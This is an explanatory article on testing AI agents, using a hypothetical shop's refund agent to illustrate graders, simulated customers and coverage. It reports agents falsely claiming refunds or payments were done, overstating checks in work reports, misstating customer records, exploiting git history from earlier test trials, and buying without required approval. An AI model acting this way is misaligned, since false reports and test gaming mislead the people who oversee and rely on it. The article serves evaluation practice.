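# Evaluating AI agents inside products, and using AI agents to test software

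## Two roles for AI agents: product feature and software tester

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, until it finishes the job or something stops it. The model by itself only produces text. The ordinary code around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. For example, when the model writes a request to look up order 1182, the harness checks that it allows such requests, queries the database and adds the answer to the model's next input. The harness also enforces limits, such as how many steps the agent may take or how much money it may move.

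The model and its harness both shape what an agent does, so a company learns rather little about its agent by testing the model alone. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats the model, control logic, tools and stored state together as the software that developers build and maintain. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies the same view to measurement and says that an agent's score measures the model and harness working together. If either one is replaced, the old score no longer applies. *Position* (2026) takes a broader view and treats the agent in its environment as the unit to evaluate.

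The phrase "AI agent testing" has two meanings. IBM uses it to mean checking, before deployment, that an agent is reliable and safe and does what its makers intended. Others use it to mean using agents to test software. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, reported a survey in which two-thirds of companies either used several AI agents to test software or planned to.

Ge and colleagues distinguish the two as "software engineering for Agents" and "Agents for software engineering", and their survey covers only the first. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies software testers around the world, recently made the same distinction. Version 1.0 of its AI Testing certificate covered both subjects, but version 2.0, with a syllabus dated April 2026, covers only the testing of AI-based systems. ISTQB's *CT-AI Version 2.0*, a page of questions and answers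 about the change, refers readers who want to use AI for testing to a separate certificate.

### One shop, two agents

An online shop that sells kitchen goods might use two AI agents. The first is a support agent that helps customers with problems. It can look up orders, read the returns policy and issue refunds of up to $100, while staff handle larger refunds. Before the shop releases a new version of its site, the second agent gets a copy of the shop with invented customers and a dummy payment card, and an instruction to find out whether the checkout works. The support agent is a product agent because it is part of what the shop offers and acts for the shop and its customers. The second is a tester agent, whose job is to find faults in software or to say whether the software works.

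The support agent is itself the software being tested, and once it is live it handles real orders and real money. Its typical failure is a mistake about a refund. It might refund $64 for a kettle that the customer never sent back, refuse a refund that the shop owes, or promise one that never arrives. The shop loses money in the first case and the customer does in the other two, at least until the customer complains.

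A tester agent tests software, such as a checkout, and reports what it finds. It doesn't need access to live systems or real data. Slack's *Agentic Testing* describes more than 200 agent-driven tests that engineers at the workplace-messaging company ran only in test workspaces with non-production data. A tester agent's report can be wrong because it raises a false alarm or misses a real fault. Ministry of Testing's glossary entry *False Positive* traces false alarms in automated tests to causes such as data that loads too slowly for the test, while the application itself is fine. Developers then spend hours looking for a fault that isn't there. A missed fault affects whoever encounters it after release.

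*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, describes a case in which a developer asked an agent to re-verify a piece of work item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all 10 tasks were in place. In the next message, the developer reported an error because the feature needed a database column that did not exist. Although the agent was not a specialised tester, it was doing a tester's job, and the check the developer had explicitly asked for would have caught the fault.

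A tester agent also differs from the scripted tests that software companies have run for decades. Slack describes the usual script as a fixed journey through the screens (click, click, type, check), whereas an agent gets a goal and has to find out whether a user could reach it. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) adds that such an agent can watch for changes in the software, create or select tests, and hand tasks to other agents. People can read a script before they trust it, but they have to supervise an agent and judge whether the evidence it returns is good.

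### System under test, oracle and regression test

Since long before language models, testers have used the term "system under test" for whatever a test is meant to evaluate, which is the checkout in one case and the support agent in the other. Everything else in the test is apparatus. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, insist on defining this boundary before a run, because a test of a support agent often includes other software actors, such as a simulated user (a language model that plays the customer). If the conversation fails because the simulated user fails to supply its order number, the defect is in the apparatus, and the shop should not count it against the agent. The tester agent itself becomes the system under test when someone wants to know how many faults it catches.

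A test fails when the actual result does not match the expected result. An oracle is the source of the expected result. Under the definition in the *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* from ASTQB, the American affiliate of ISTQB, an oracle can be an existing system, a user manual or a person's specialised knowledge, but not the code.

A tester can miss a fault if it takes its expected results from the code it is testing. Suppose a shop advertises a voucher for 10% off, but a programmer typed 0.99 instead of 0.90, so an $80 basket comes to $79.20 instead of $72. A tester that calculates the expected price from the shop's published terms finds the fault, but one that calculates it from the code expects $79.20 and passes the checkout. The difficulty of finding a source of correct answers that is independent of the software is called the test oracle problem, which Barr, Harman and colleagues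 survey.

Once the programmer has fixed the voucher, the shop keeps the test and reruns it after every later change. A test used this way, to check that what worked still works, is called a regression test. Agents need regression tests at least as much as checkouts do, because changing the model, an instruction or a tool can break behaviour that the shop had already accepted. Anthropic advises that an agent should pass nearly all of its regression tests, so that any drop in the score is a sign that something broke.

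With an oracle in hand, a tester's verdict on any one point falls into one of four boxes.

| | The checkout has a fault | The checkout works |
|---|---|---|
| **The tester reports a fault** | Fault found | False alarm |
| **The tester reports no fault** | Missed fault | Correct pass |

Testers also call a false alarm a false positive and a missed fault a false negative, which confuses newcomers because "positive" here means bad news about the software. ASTQB lists the clearer synonyms "false-fail" and "false-pass". People usually discover a false alarm when they look for the fault and don't find it. But a missed fault looks like a correct pass until a customer runs into it, so a tester agent's report of no faults is hard to evaluate from the report alone.

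### What the agent wrote and what happened

The terms for evaluating agents used here follow Anthropic's definitions. A task is one test with a defined start and success criteria. For the support agent, a task might start with a database in which a customer bought a $64 kettle that arrived broken five days ago, and require exactly one refund of $64 on that order by the end. A trial is one attempt at the task. The transcript is the full record of the trial, including every message, tool call, and tool result. The outcome is the state of the world when the trial ends, which for a refund means what is in the shop's database.

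A grader scores the trial. It can be code, a judge model (a language model used as a grader) or a person, and one trial can have several graders. Anthropic gives the example of a refund task. Code checks that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the amount was no more than $100. A judge model scores whether the agent showed empathy.

Transcript and outcome need separate names because they can differ. Suppose the payment service times out when the agent calls the refund tool, but the agent still writes "Your refund has been issued." The transcript then reports a refund that isn't in the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and measures how often it happens on tau2-bench, a public benchmark that simulates customer-service tasks and checks the final state of the database. In the retail part,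 agents failed 895 of 4,029 trials. In 47% of those failures, or about one retail trial in ten, the agent's closing message said it had done something it had not.

The models in that count include Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which have since had successors, so the rate for a current agent may well be different. Advani also used a crude method to sort the messages, matching phrases such as "has been processed", although human labels agreed with it on 91.5% of a sample of 200. Only 3% of failures were false successes in the telecom part, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently, which suggests that such checks may help prevent false successes.

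Newer tests include the distinction in their scoring. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 420 office tasks and counted a pass only when both the reply and the database were correct. Across 124 combinations of model, harness and tool interface, pass rates ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%.

A false report can also do damage within the same trial. In a booking task from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked the Pay button and then reported a "Payment has been completed" dialog that had never appeared. It then created real calendar entries from reservation details it had never seen either.

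A tester agent can go wrong in the same way, and the error matters more because its report is all it delivers. Some evidence comes from coding agents, which also report on work they have just checked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it catalogued overstated what the work had achieved, though this figure doesn't measure how common unfaithful claims are. In 56 of the unfaithful claims, the agent took a partial check as proof of the whole. One agent had run a rebuilt plugin only against a mock client, which stands in for the real one, but claimed more in its report than that check could support. A tester agent at the shop would make the same mistake if it reported "checkout works" after seeing the confirmation page, without looking for the order in the database.

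### Why one expected answer is not enough

A software test usually compares the output with one fixed expected answer. This works well for the checkout, where two mugs at $12 each plus $5 shipping must always come to $29, and any other total is a fault.

A character-by-character comparison doesn't work for the support agent. "I've refunded $64 to your card" and "Your $64 is on its way back to you" are both correct, but comparing against either would reject the other. Even plain numbers can be wrongly rejected. Anthropic describes a research benchmark whose grader marked down "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

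An agent can usually process a refund in several good ways, so comparing its steps instead of its wording is also unreliable. It can find the order by its number or by the customer's email address, and it can read the returns policy before or after doing so. Anthropic found tests that require a particular sequence of tool calls too brittle, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. Liu and colleagues know one working route for each of their office tasks, but they keep it hidden and let the agent take any other route that the tools support.

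Sometimes the expected outcome is open to dispute. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on tau2-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers its solution better for the user than the one the test expected, though the airline might disagree. A shop would want to know if its support agent finds loopholes in the returns policy, however it decides to score them.

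The agent's freedom to choose its own steps needs limits, though. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a travel agent that gets its client to the right destination by making a purchase without the required approval. Judged by the result alone, it succeeded. The shop has the same problem if its agent refunds the right $64 without first verifying who is asking. A sensible test therefore checks the outcome and the few steps that the agent must take or must never take, and leaves the rest up to the agent.

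Last, the same agent can succeed at a task on one trial and fail on the next. The ISTQB syllabus therefore expects acceptance criteria for AI-based systems to be thresholds or statistics more often than a single pass or fail. The shop might require the right refund in at least 98 of 100 trials and no refund above $100 in any of them. The tester agent also varies. Two runs over the same checkout can visit different pages and try different vouchers, so a run that finds no bugs may never have tried the broken voucher.

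## Building tests for an agent inside a product

A test of the shop's support agent can be almost free or quite expensive, depending on how much of the real system it uses. If prewritten replies replace the model, the test finishes almost at once and has no model fees. A full conversation with a simulated customer needs many calls to two models, and a conversation with a real person adds the cost of wages.

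In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), Kohl, Kruse and colleagues at the carmaker BMW and Amazon Web Services apply the test pyramid, an old idea from software development, to agents. Developers write many cheap tests of single components, fewer tests of components working together, and fewer still of the whole agent from the user's side. Each layer runs only if the one below it passed, so a broken refund tool stops the run before the shop pays for any test conversations.

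### Testing the harness with scripted replies

The shop can test its refund tool without a model. A developer can call the tool with $64 and check that the refund appears in a test database, then call it with $164 and check that it rejects the request. Testing gets harder when the code depends on what the model writes, because the model may write something different next time.

Kohl and colleagues get around this with a mock, a stand-in that accepts the same requests as the model but returns replies that the tester recorded or wrote beforehand. While the agent runs, the harness saves a trace, which lists every step the agent takes to answer a message, including each tool call with its inputs and results. The test applies assertions, lines of code that compare the trace with what should have happened and fail the test if the two differ. They call this structural testing, because it checks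 the steps inside the agent. At the shop, a mocked model could request a refund of $150, and an assertion would check that the harness blocked it. A tester might have to run many conversations before the real model made that mistake.

A tester can also switch from the mock to the real model partway through a conversation. In a test of a driver-assistance agent, Kohl and colleagues scripted the greeting and a check of the car, then let the real model handle a driver who wanted winter tires the next Monday. The assertions checked that the agent looked up free appointments and booked one for the right job. They did not check its wording, so a team can run such tests in German or Chinese just by translating the customer's lines. After a complaint, developers can also take the customer's messages from the trace, script the agent's side up to the point where it went wrong, and keep the result as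 a regression test.

The tests of the driver-assistance prototype covered 96% of its code, although that was only 136 statements. Kohl and colleagues found failures easier to trace with structural tests, but they didn't compare projects with and without such tests, so we don't know how much time or money the tests save.

Larger projects often test much less. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular open-source agent systems, focusing on the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool request and determines whether to carry it out. On average, the projects' own tests ran 44% of the lines of this code. The researchers also planted small faults in it and reran the tests, which caught 33.6% of the faults. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without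 detecting them. A team that measures only how many lines its tests run would overlook that 26%.

The ten systems varied widely in how thoroughly they were tested. Tests for Kimi Code, a coding agent, ran 93% of the model-dependent lines and caught 71% of the planted faults, compared with 5% and 4% for RD-Agent, which automates research and development. All ten projects use mocks, so mocks alone can't explain the difference. After reading the test code, Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's results to its reusable helpers, which produce realistic model replies, tool results and server responses. Developers can use these helpers to test code deep in the harness without assembling everything by hand.

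Tests also cover some decisions more thoroughly than others. Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 points where the harness code branches on something derived from the model's output. Tests had tried every outcome at 38% of the points that handle tool calls, but at only 18% of those that handle recovery from errors. A shop that tests this way would know that a normal refund goes through, but might not know what its harness does when the payment service times out, which is when an agent may announce a refund that never happened. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a similar finding that only 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects deal with security, performance, resilience and other requirements beyond the basic function.

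These gaps hide real bugs. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to write the missing tests, and it found 122 bugs in the systems they studied. Developers had confirmed 69 of them when the paper was submitted.

### Whole tasks from real failures

Scripted tests show how the harness handles a given model reply. Testing whether the model would give that reply requires running the real model on whole tasks.

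Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and has seen teams delay building tests because they think they need hundreds. Early in development, a change to an agent tends to have a large effect, which a small set of tasks can detect. A mature agent needs more tasks and harder ones, because its improvements are smaller. The shop could start with whatever staff already check by hand before a release, then go through its bug tracker and complaints. The case of the customer who got $64 for a kettle that never came back would make a good early task.

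Two experts should be able to judge an attempt at the task separately and reach the same verdict. Anthropic also recommends a reference solution, a known correct result that should pass every grader. If it fails, the test is wrong. Without a reference solution, a team may spend days trying to improve an agent on a test that no agent could pass.

Tasks should include cases where the agent should hold back. Anthropic learned this from web search in its Claude app, where the model had to search for the weather but answer from memory when someone asked who founded Apple. Testing only questions that needed a search could have produced a model that searched for almost everything, and Anthropic needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right. A shop that tests its agent only on refunds it owes could end up with an agent that refunds everyone.

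Each trial also needs a clean environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the saved record of changes to the code) from previous trials. Leftover data can also lower a score. If the kettle refund from the first trial is still in the shop's database during the second, a good agent will see that the customer already has the money and refuse, and the test will mark it wrong. Restoring the database from a saved copy before each trial prevents both problems.

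Shared resource limits are harder to spot. If ten trials fail because the test machine ran out of memory, one machine problem looks like ten agent failures.

### A customer with a hidden goal

Testing a support agent requires a customer for it to talk to, and hiring people for every trial would be slow and expensive. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to play the customer. The agent receives a policy document and a set of tools that read or change a database. The simulated customer receives a written instruction with its identity, goal and preferences, which the agent never sees. The customer can't see the agent's tool calls. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation. Code then compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent told the customer any figures the task required.

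The retail part has 115 tasks, with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items from the same order, but the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The hidden instruction therefore specifies that the customer prefers whichever option saves the most money and wants to know both amounts. The only correct change to the database is the return of the bottle for $54.04, and the agent must also mention that the exchange would have saved $41.64.

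Yao and colleagues needed that kind of precision because their grader accepts only one final database. They wrote an instruction, ran a trial, read the transcript and revised any wording that would have let the customer choose differently. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks with few or no successes. They acknowledge that an agent can still pass after breaking the policy, for example by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

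The simulated customer in τ-bench can only talk, but people who call about a broken phone usually have to do something to it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) gives tools to both the agent and the customer. In its telecom tasks, the customer may have to restart a device or change a setting while the agent gives directions. The state of the simulated device limits what the customer can do and see, so the model playing the customer has less room to make things up. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything themselves.

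Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, released τ³-bench in March 2026. It adds tasks that involve searching large collections of company documents or talking to customers by voice, and corrects existing tasks using fixes from outside users. A separate benchmark, *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), simulates customers who show emotion. Its tasks need 6.5 tool calls on average, compared with 3.0 in τ-bench.

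### One refund test in full

The shop could use the same design for its broken kettle. The customer and her orders are invented.

| Part of the test | Contents |
|---|---|
| **Starting database** | The clock reads June 10 in every trial. Dana Ruiz has two orders. Order 1182, delivered on June 5, contains a $64 kettle and a $12 mug. Order 1107, delivered on March 2, contains another $64 kettle. She paid for both by card, and neither has a refund. |
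| **Hidden goal** | You are Dana Ruiz. A kettle arrived a few days ago with a cracked base, and you want your money back. You don't mind whether it goes to your card or becomes shop credit. You don't have the order number, but you know your email address and postcode. Give details only when the agent asks. |
| **Policy** | Check the customer's email address and postcode before discussing an order. Customers can claim a refund for a broken item within 30 days of delivery. Refund the price of that item, to the original card or as shop credit. State the amount and get the customer's agreement first. Pass refunds above $100 to staff. |
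| **Tools** | Find a customer, read an order, issue a refund, pass the case to staff. |
| **Acceptable end state 1** | One refund of $64 to the card, for the kettle in order 1182. Nothing else has changed. |
| **Acceptable end state 2** | One refund of $64 as shop credit, for the kettle in order 1182. Nothing else has changed. |

The test fails if the final database differs from the expected one. The agent might have refunded $76 for the whole order, picked the kettle from March, issued the refund twice, or passed the case to staff when it should have settled it itself. The comparison has to ignore details that can vary between correct runs, such as the refund's reference number and exact time. The clock has to be fixed because the 30 days would otherwise run out, and by mid-July the correct response would be to refuse the refund.

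Yao and colleagues would probably remove the second end state by having Dana insist on her card. That would make grading simpler, but many real customers have no preference, and the shop may want to see how its agent handles them.

The test also needs to check the transcript to confirm that the agent verified Dana's identity and that it got her agreement before it paid. Before using the test, a developer should run a script that performs the correct steps and confirm that every check passes, then confirm that an agent that does nothing fails.

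Either of two small changes gives the shop a test in which the agent should not issue a refund. If the kettle in order 1182 arrived on April 20 and Dana's story changes to match, the database must end up the same as it started. If the kettle cost $140, the agent should pass the case to staff.

### Simulated customers compared with people

Dana, the simulated customer, is the least certain part of this test. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the model that plays the customer can change an agent's score. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the same agent succeeded in 67.0% of trials when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A shop that upgraded its simulated customer between two releases could easily mistake the higher score for an improvement in its agent.

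In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks of τ-bench, then repeated the tasks with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, reaching up to 77.8%.

The simulated customers were easier to deal with. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns and polite ones in 15%, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o. A simulator may also give a name, email address, order number and date in its first message, where a person would just ask for help with a return. The agent then never has to find out what is missing.

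The errors don't all go in one direction, though. Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five trials with a simulated customer. On tasks where it had failed all five, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. Part of this may be chance, because an agent that failed a task five times through bad luck would probably do better on the next attempt with anyone. But that kind of luck can't explain why the average gap between simulated and human results was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7). The agent also succeeded in fewer of the first group's tasks (39.4%) than the second's (50.6%). A shop that tests only with simulated customers could miss a difference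 like this.

Conversations with simulated customers also fail for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but 24.5% of those with people. People more often misunderstood something or left out part of the request. But the people in both studies were acting out written instructions, while real customers already know what their problem is. Agents may therefore succeed more often with real customers than they did with these participants.

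A stronger model isn't necessarily better at simulating a customer. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on its resemblance to people. The best reached 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Outside the GPT series, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its score. Four models trained specifically to imitate people did no better than the rest. Zhou and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Naous and colleagues, who found that better assistants don't make better simulated users.

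Prompting has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the gap for some groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. But when Zhou and colleagues wrote a more human persona for GPT-5-mini, its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. An angry simulated customer may therefore be useful for testing even if it isn't realistic.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. The shop could run every task with simulated customers at each release and ask people to play the customer in a dozen of them. If two versions of the agent rank in the opposite order with people, the shop shouldn't use the simulated score to choose between them.

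### Generating tasks from the agent's tools

Tasks drawn from past failures cover only what has already gone wrong. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, since renamed TAI3, that generates tasks from the documentation of the agent's tools. For each input a tool accepts, a language model divides the possible values into three categories, each with its own correct response. The agent should carry out a valid request, reject or question an invalid one, and ask for more information when a request leaves out something essential.

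The model then divides each category into smaller groups and writes a task for each group. For the amount in the shop's refund tool, the valid groups might be whole dollars and amounts with cents, and the invalid groups might be negative amounts and amounts above the item's price. "I'd like some of my money back" would be an incomplete request.

Next, the method rewords each task without changing what the user wants. "Refund the $64 I paid" could become "It was $70, but I had a $6 voucher, so I want back what I paid." Running an agent is slow, so a small model first estimates which versions are most likely to mislead the agent, and the method tests the agent only on those.

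Some of the mistakes Feng and colleagues found could be serious. When a user asked a smart-lock agent to let a guest in every week, which the lock didn't support, the agent gave the guest permanent access.

They tried the method on 80 tools from five fields, including finance and healthcare. With up to five attempts per group, it exposed at least one error in 45% to 85% of the groups, depending on the field, the category and the model behind the agent. It consistently found more than a simpler rewording method. The main experiments used small, old models such as GPT-4o-mini, and current agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

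The method has two weaknesses for a shop. A language model decides whether a reworded task still means the same thing, and if it gets that wrong, the test may fail an agent that correctly did what the new wording asked. The method also leaves out company policy. It can produce an impossible refund amount from the tool's documentation, but it wouldn't account for the 30-day limit.

### What coverage means for an agent

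Testers can also use the groups in TAI3 to measure what a set of tests has missed. Feng and colleagues checked two existing benchmarks this way. Agent-SafetyBench's 60 test cases for a tool that sends email covered only 11% of the groups of valid inputs. ToolEmu had no invalid inputs for the tools the researchers examined.

For ordinary code, coverage usually means the share of lines or branches that the tests run. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted equivalent for agents, and recent proposals count different things. The simplest measure in *AgentAssay* (2026) is the share of an agent's tools that the tests use, so tests that use three of ten tools score 30%. This measure counts one trivial call to a tool as much as a hundred varied ones, so *AgentAssay* also measures paths, states, boundary values and models. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) is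 aimed at systems of several agents. It counts the agents the tests have reached, the handovers they have exercised between agents, and the permitted and forbidden links they have exercised between agents and tools.

*Skill Coverage* (2026) comes closest to what the shop needs, because it counts written rules. Each rule has a condition that says when it applies and a description of the expected behaviour. A judge model reads the transcripts to identify which rules applied, after two people label a sample to check that the model agrees with them. The test with Dana's $64 kettle covers the identity check, but however many times the shop runs it, it won't cover the rule that refunds above $100 must go to staff, which the $140 version would cover.

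## Grading what the agent did

Code, judge models and people notice different things in a trial, so the choice of grader affects which faults the shop finds.

### One refund, three graders

Suppose the shop runs its kettle test, and Dana, the simulated customer, writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked base. The agent asks for her email address and postcode. She sends only the email address, but the agent looks up her order anyway. It tells her that customers have 60 days to report a broken item, although the policy allows 30. It then offers to return $64 to her card. She agrees, and the agent issues the refund and promises that the money will arrive tomorrow.

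| What the agent did | Code | Judge model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refunded $64 once, for the right kettle** | Confirms it in the database | Can confirm it only with the database record | Can confirm it only with the database record |
| **Went ahead without the postcode** | Catches it if a developer wrote a check for it | Catches it if the rubric asks | Should catch it, but may skim past it |
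| **Gave a deadline of 60 days** | Misses it | Should catch it if the policy is in the prompt | Catches it if they know the policy |
| **Promised the money for tomorrow** | Misses it | May miss it, because the policy gives no arrival time | Catches it if they know how long card refunds take |

A check of the final database would pass this trial, since the right refund is there. A person or an automated grader has to examine the transcript to check the other three rows.

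Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible and with judge models where code won't work, and using people sparingly to check both. Code is fast and cheap and gives the same result every time, but a developer has to think of each check in advance. A judge model can handle free text, but it costs more and may grade the same transcript differently the second time.

Code graders also make mistakes. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) compared a code grader with human judgments on 200 solutions to scientific tasks. The grader wrongly accepted about 2% of the bad solutions and wrongly rejected about 2% of the good ones, mostly over rounding and equivalent geometric shapes.

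People also miss faults. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people separately read 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One found faults in 15 conversations and the other in 9. They disagreed about eight, and in seven of those, one reader had missed a real fault.

The shop also has to decide how to combine the verdicts. Anthropic suggests partial credit for tasks with several parts, because an agent that verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit seems right for measuring progress, but a correct refund shouldn't make up for a missing identity check. The shop should therefore fail Dana's trial however well the rest went.

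### Outcomes or paths

Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced instead of the path it took, because it finds checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls too brittle. But its refund test requires an identity check, which is a step on the path, so the disagreement over whether to grade the path is narrower than this advice suggests.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) give the strongest evidence for checking the steps an agent took. They ran three models on τ-bench and used a judge model to look for violations in the trials that the benchmark counted as successes. The judge found at least one violation in 27% to 78% of those trials, depending on the model and the part of the benchmark. In the retail part, counting only successes with no violations found lowered GPT-5's success rate from 79% to 58%, Kimi K2 Thinking's from 61% to 27%, and Mistral Large 3's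 from 68% to 16%, which put Mistral below Kimi.

In one of these successes, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but described her as a Gold member in its handover note to staff. It passed because the test only required it to look up the profile and leave the database unchanged. In another, the agent booked the right flight but told the customer it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m.

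The 27% to 78% range depends on a broad definition of a violation. Cao and colleagues treat a misstated baggage allowance as seriously as a forbidden cancellation. They found that only 24% to 35% of the errors in the airline part were actions or offers that broke policy. Most of the rest were false statements about the policy or the customer's data. Checking for a required sequence of tool calls would have missed those statements, so these results support reading the transcript more than prescribing the steps.

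Order does matter sometimes. In *Beyond Task Completion*, a different paper with the same main title, Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that had to close public access to a storage folder containing sensitive data. It had to assess the exposure and turn on logging before it changed anything. The agent completed the task in every run, but diagnosed the problem before acting, as required, in only 33% of runs. The test used an older model (GPT-4o), and the researchers acknowledge that their expected paths may leave out valid ones.

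Outcome checks can also pass an agent that does nothing useful when the correct outcome is no change. *Veritas* (2026) found that the reference solution leaves the database unchanged on nearly half of τ²-bench's airline tasks. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) deliberately broke an agent by telling it to transfer every customer to staff. On automatically generated tests, the agent's score fell by 7 percentage points for the airline and did not fall for retail when graded by end state. When a judge model graded the transcripts, the score fell by 22 points for the airline and 20 for retail.

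The shop test where Dana's kettle arrived on April 20 and the agent should refuse a refund has the same gap. An agent that crashed after its greeting would leave the database unchanged, just as a correct refusal would. The test therefore also needs to check that the agent explained the refusal.

A check belongs on the path if skipping the step does harm even when the final database is correct. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, check full transcripts for four things: identity verification, correct amounts, unauthorized changes and resistance to customers who try to get around the policy. For the shop, the path checks would be:

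- The agent verifies the email address and postcode before it discusses an order.
- The agent states the amount and gets the customer's agreement before it issues a refund.
- Refunds above $100 go to staff.
- What the agent tells the customer matches the policy and the tool results.

Code can grade the first and third, but the others need a judge model or a person for at least part of the grading. Only the first two depend on the sequence of steps, and each concerns a single pair of steps, so the agent can still choose when to read the policy and how to find the order.

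### Building a judge model

A judge model grades using written instructions, called a rubric. Anthropic warns that vague rubrics give inconsistent verdicts. It recommends using a separate judge for each dimension of quality. It also recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't have to make up a verdict.

One of the shop's judges could get the returns policy, the transcript and a single question: "Does everything the agent said about returns match this policy?" It would answer yes, no or unknown and quote any statement that doesn't match. A second judge would decide whether the customer agreed to the amount. Staff would read the transcripts marked "unknown".

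The rubric needs a category for every kind of failure that matters. The food-ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied had a built-in judge with three categories: intent, brand voice and personalization. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about problems with the cart or the order confirmation and filed 113 of them under brand voice.

None of those notes caused a conversation to fail, because the developers hadn't connected the judge's scores to the system's pass-or-fail verdict, which depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. In one batch of 100 conversations, every conversation passed, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. These numbers may not apply elsewhere, because they come from a single product whose test conversations overrepresented difficult cases. But any team can check whether a bad score from its judge fails the trial.

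The judge also needs evidence beyond the agent's own account. Advani found that confident closing messages mislead judge models whatever the real outcome, so the shop should include tool results and database changes in the judge's prompt. The judge may still miss failures with this evidence. Akshathala and colleagues gave a judge the execution logs of several agents investigating a slow payment service. The judge scored them 100% for both completion and safety, but checks in code showed that only 33% of the runs had met their goal and recorded an average of two breaches of production safeguards.

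Before relying on a judge, a team should compare its verdicts with human labels, as *Skill Coverage* does. The labellers should first check that they agree with each other, and the team should freeze the judge's prompt only after this comparison. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, but they had exactly the same instructions, criteria and database changes as the judge. Otherwise, a disagreement might only have meant that one side had more information.

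Real transcripts are a safer basis for this comparison than invented ones. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) used a language model to write wrong answers for testing judges. A wrong setting cut many of the Turkish answers to a few words, which made one judge appear 32 percentage points less accurate in Turkish than in English. The gap remained when the sample grew from 50 items to 500. Ballı found the error only by reading the answers, and recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items per condition before calculating anything.

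### How closely judges agree with people

Studies often report agreement as Cohen's kappa (κ), which adjusts for agreement by chance. The two people who read the food-ordering conversations agreed on 90% of them, but faults were rare, so they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. They achieved 16 of the 26 percentage points possible above chance, which gives a κ of about 0.61. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

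Some judges agree closely with human labels. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports 97.0% agreement (κ = 0.94) on whether the agent completed the task in 100 phone-agent transcripts. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) had judges assess each subgoal separately against written notes, and κ ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, though the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found κ values from 0.76 to 0.98 for labelling the purpose of individual actions, a narrower task than deciding whether a whole trial succeeded.

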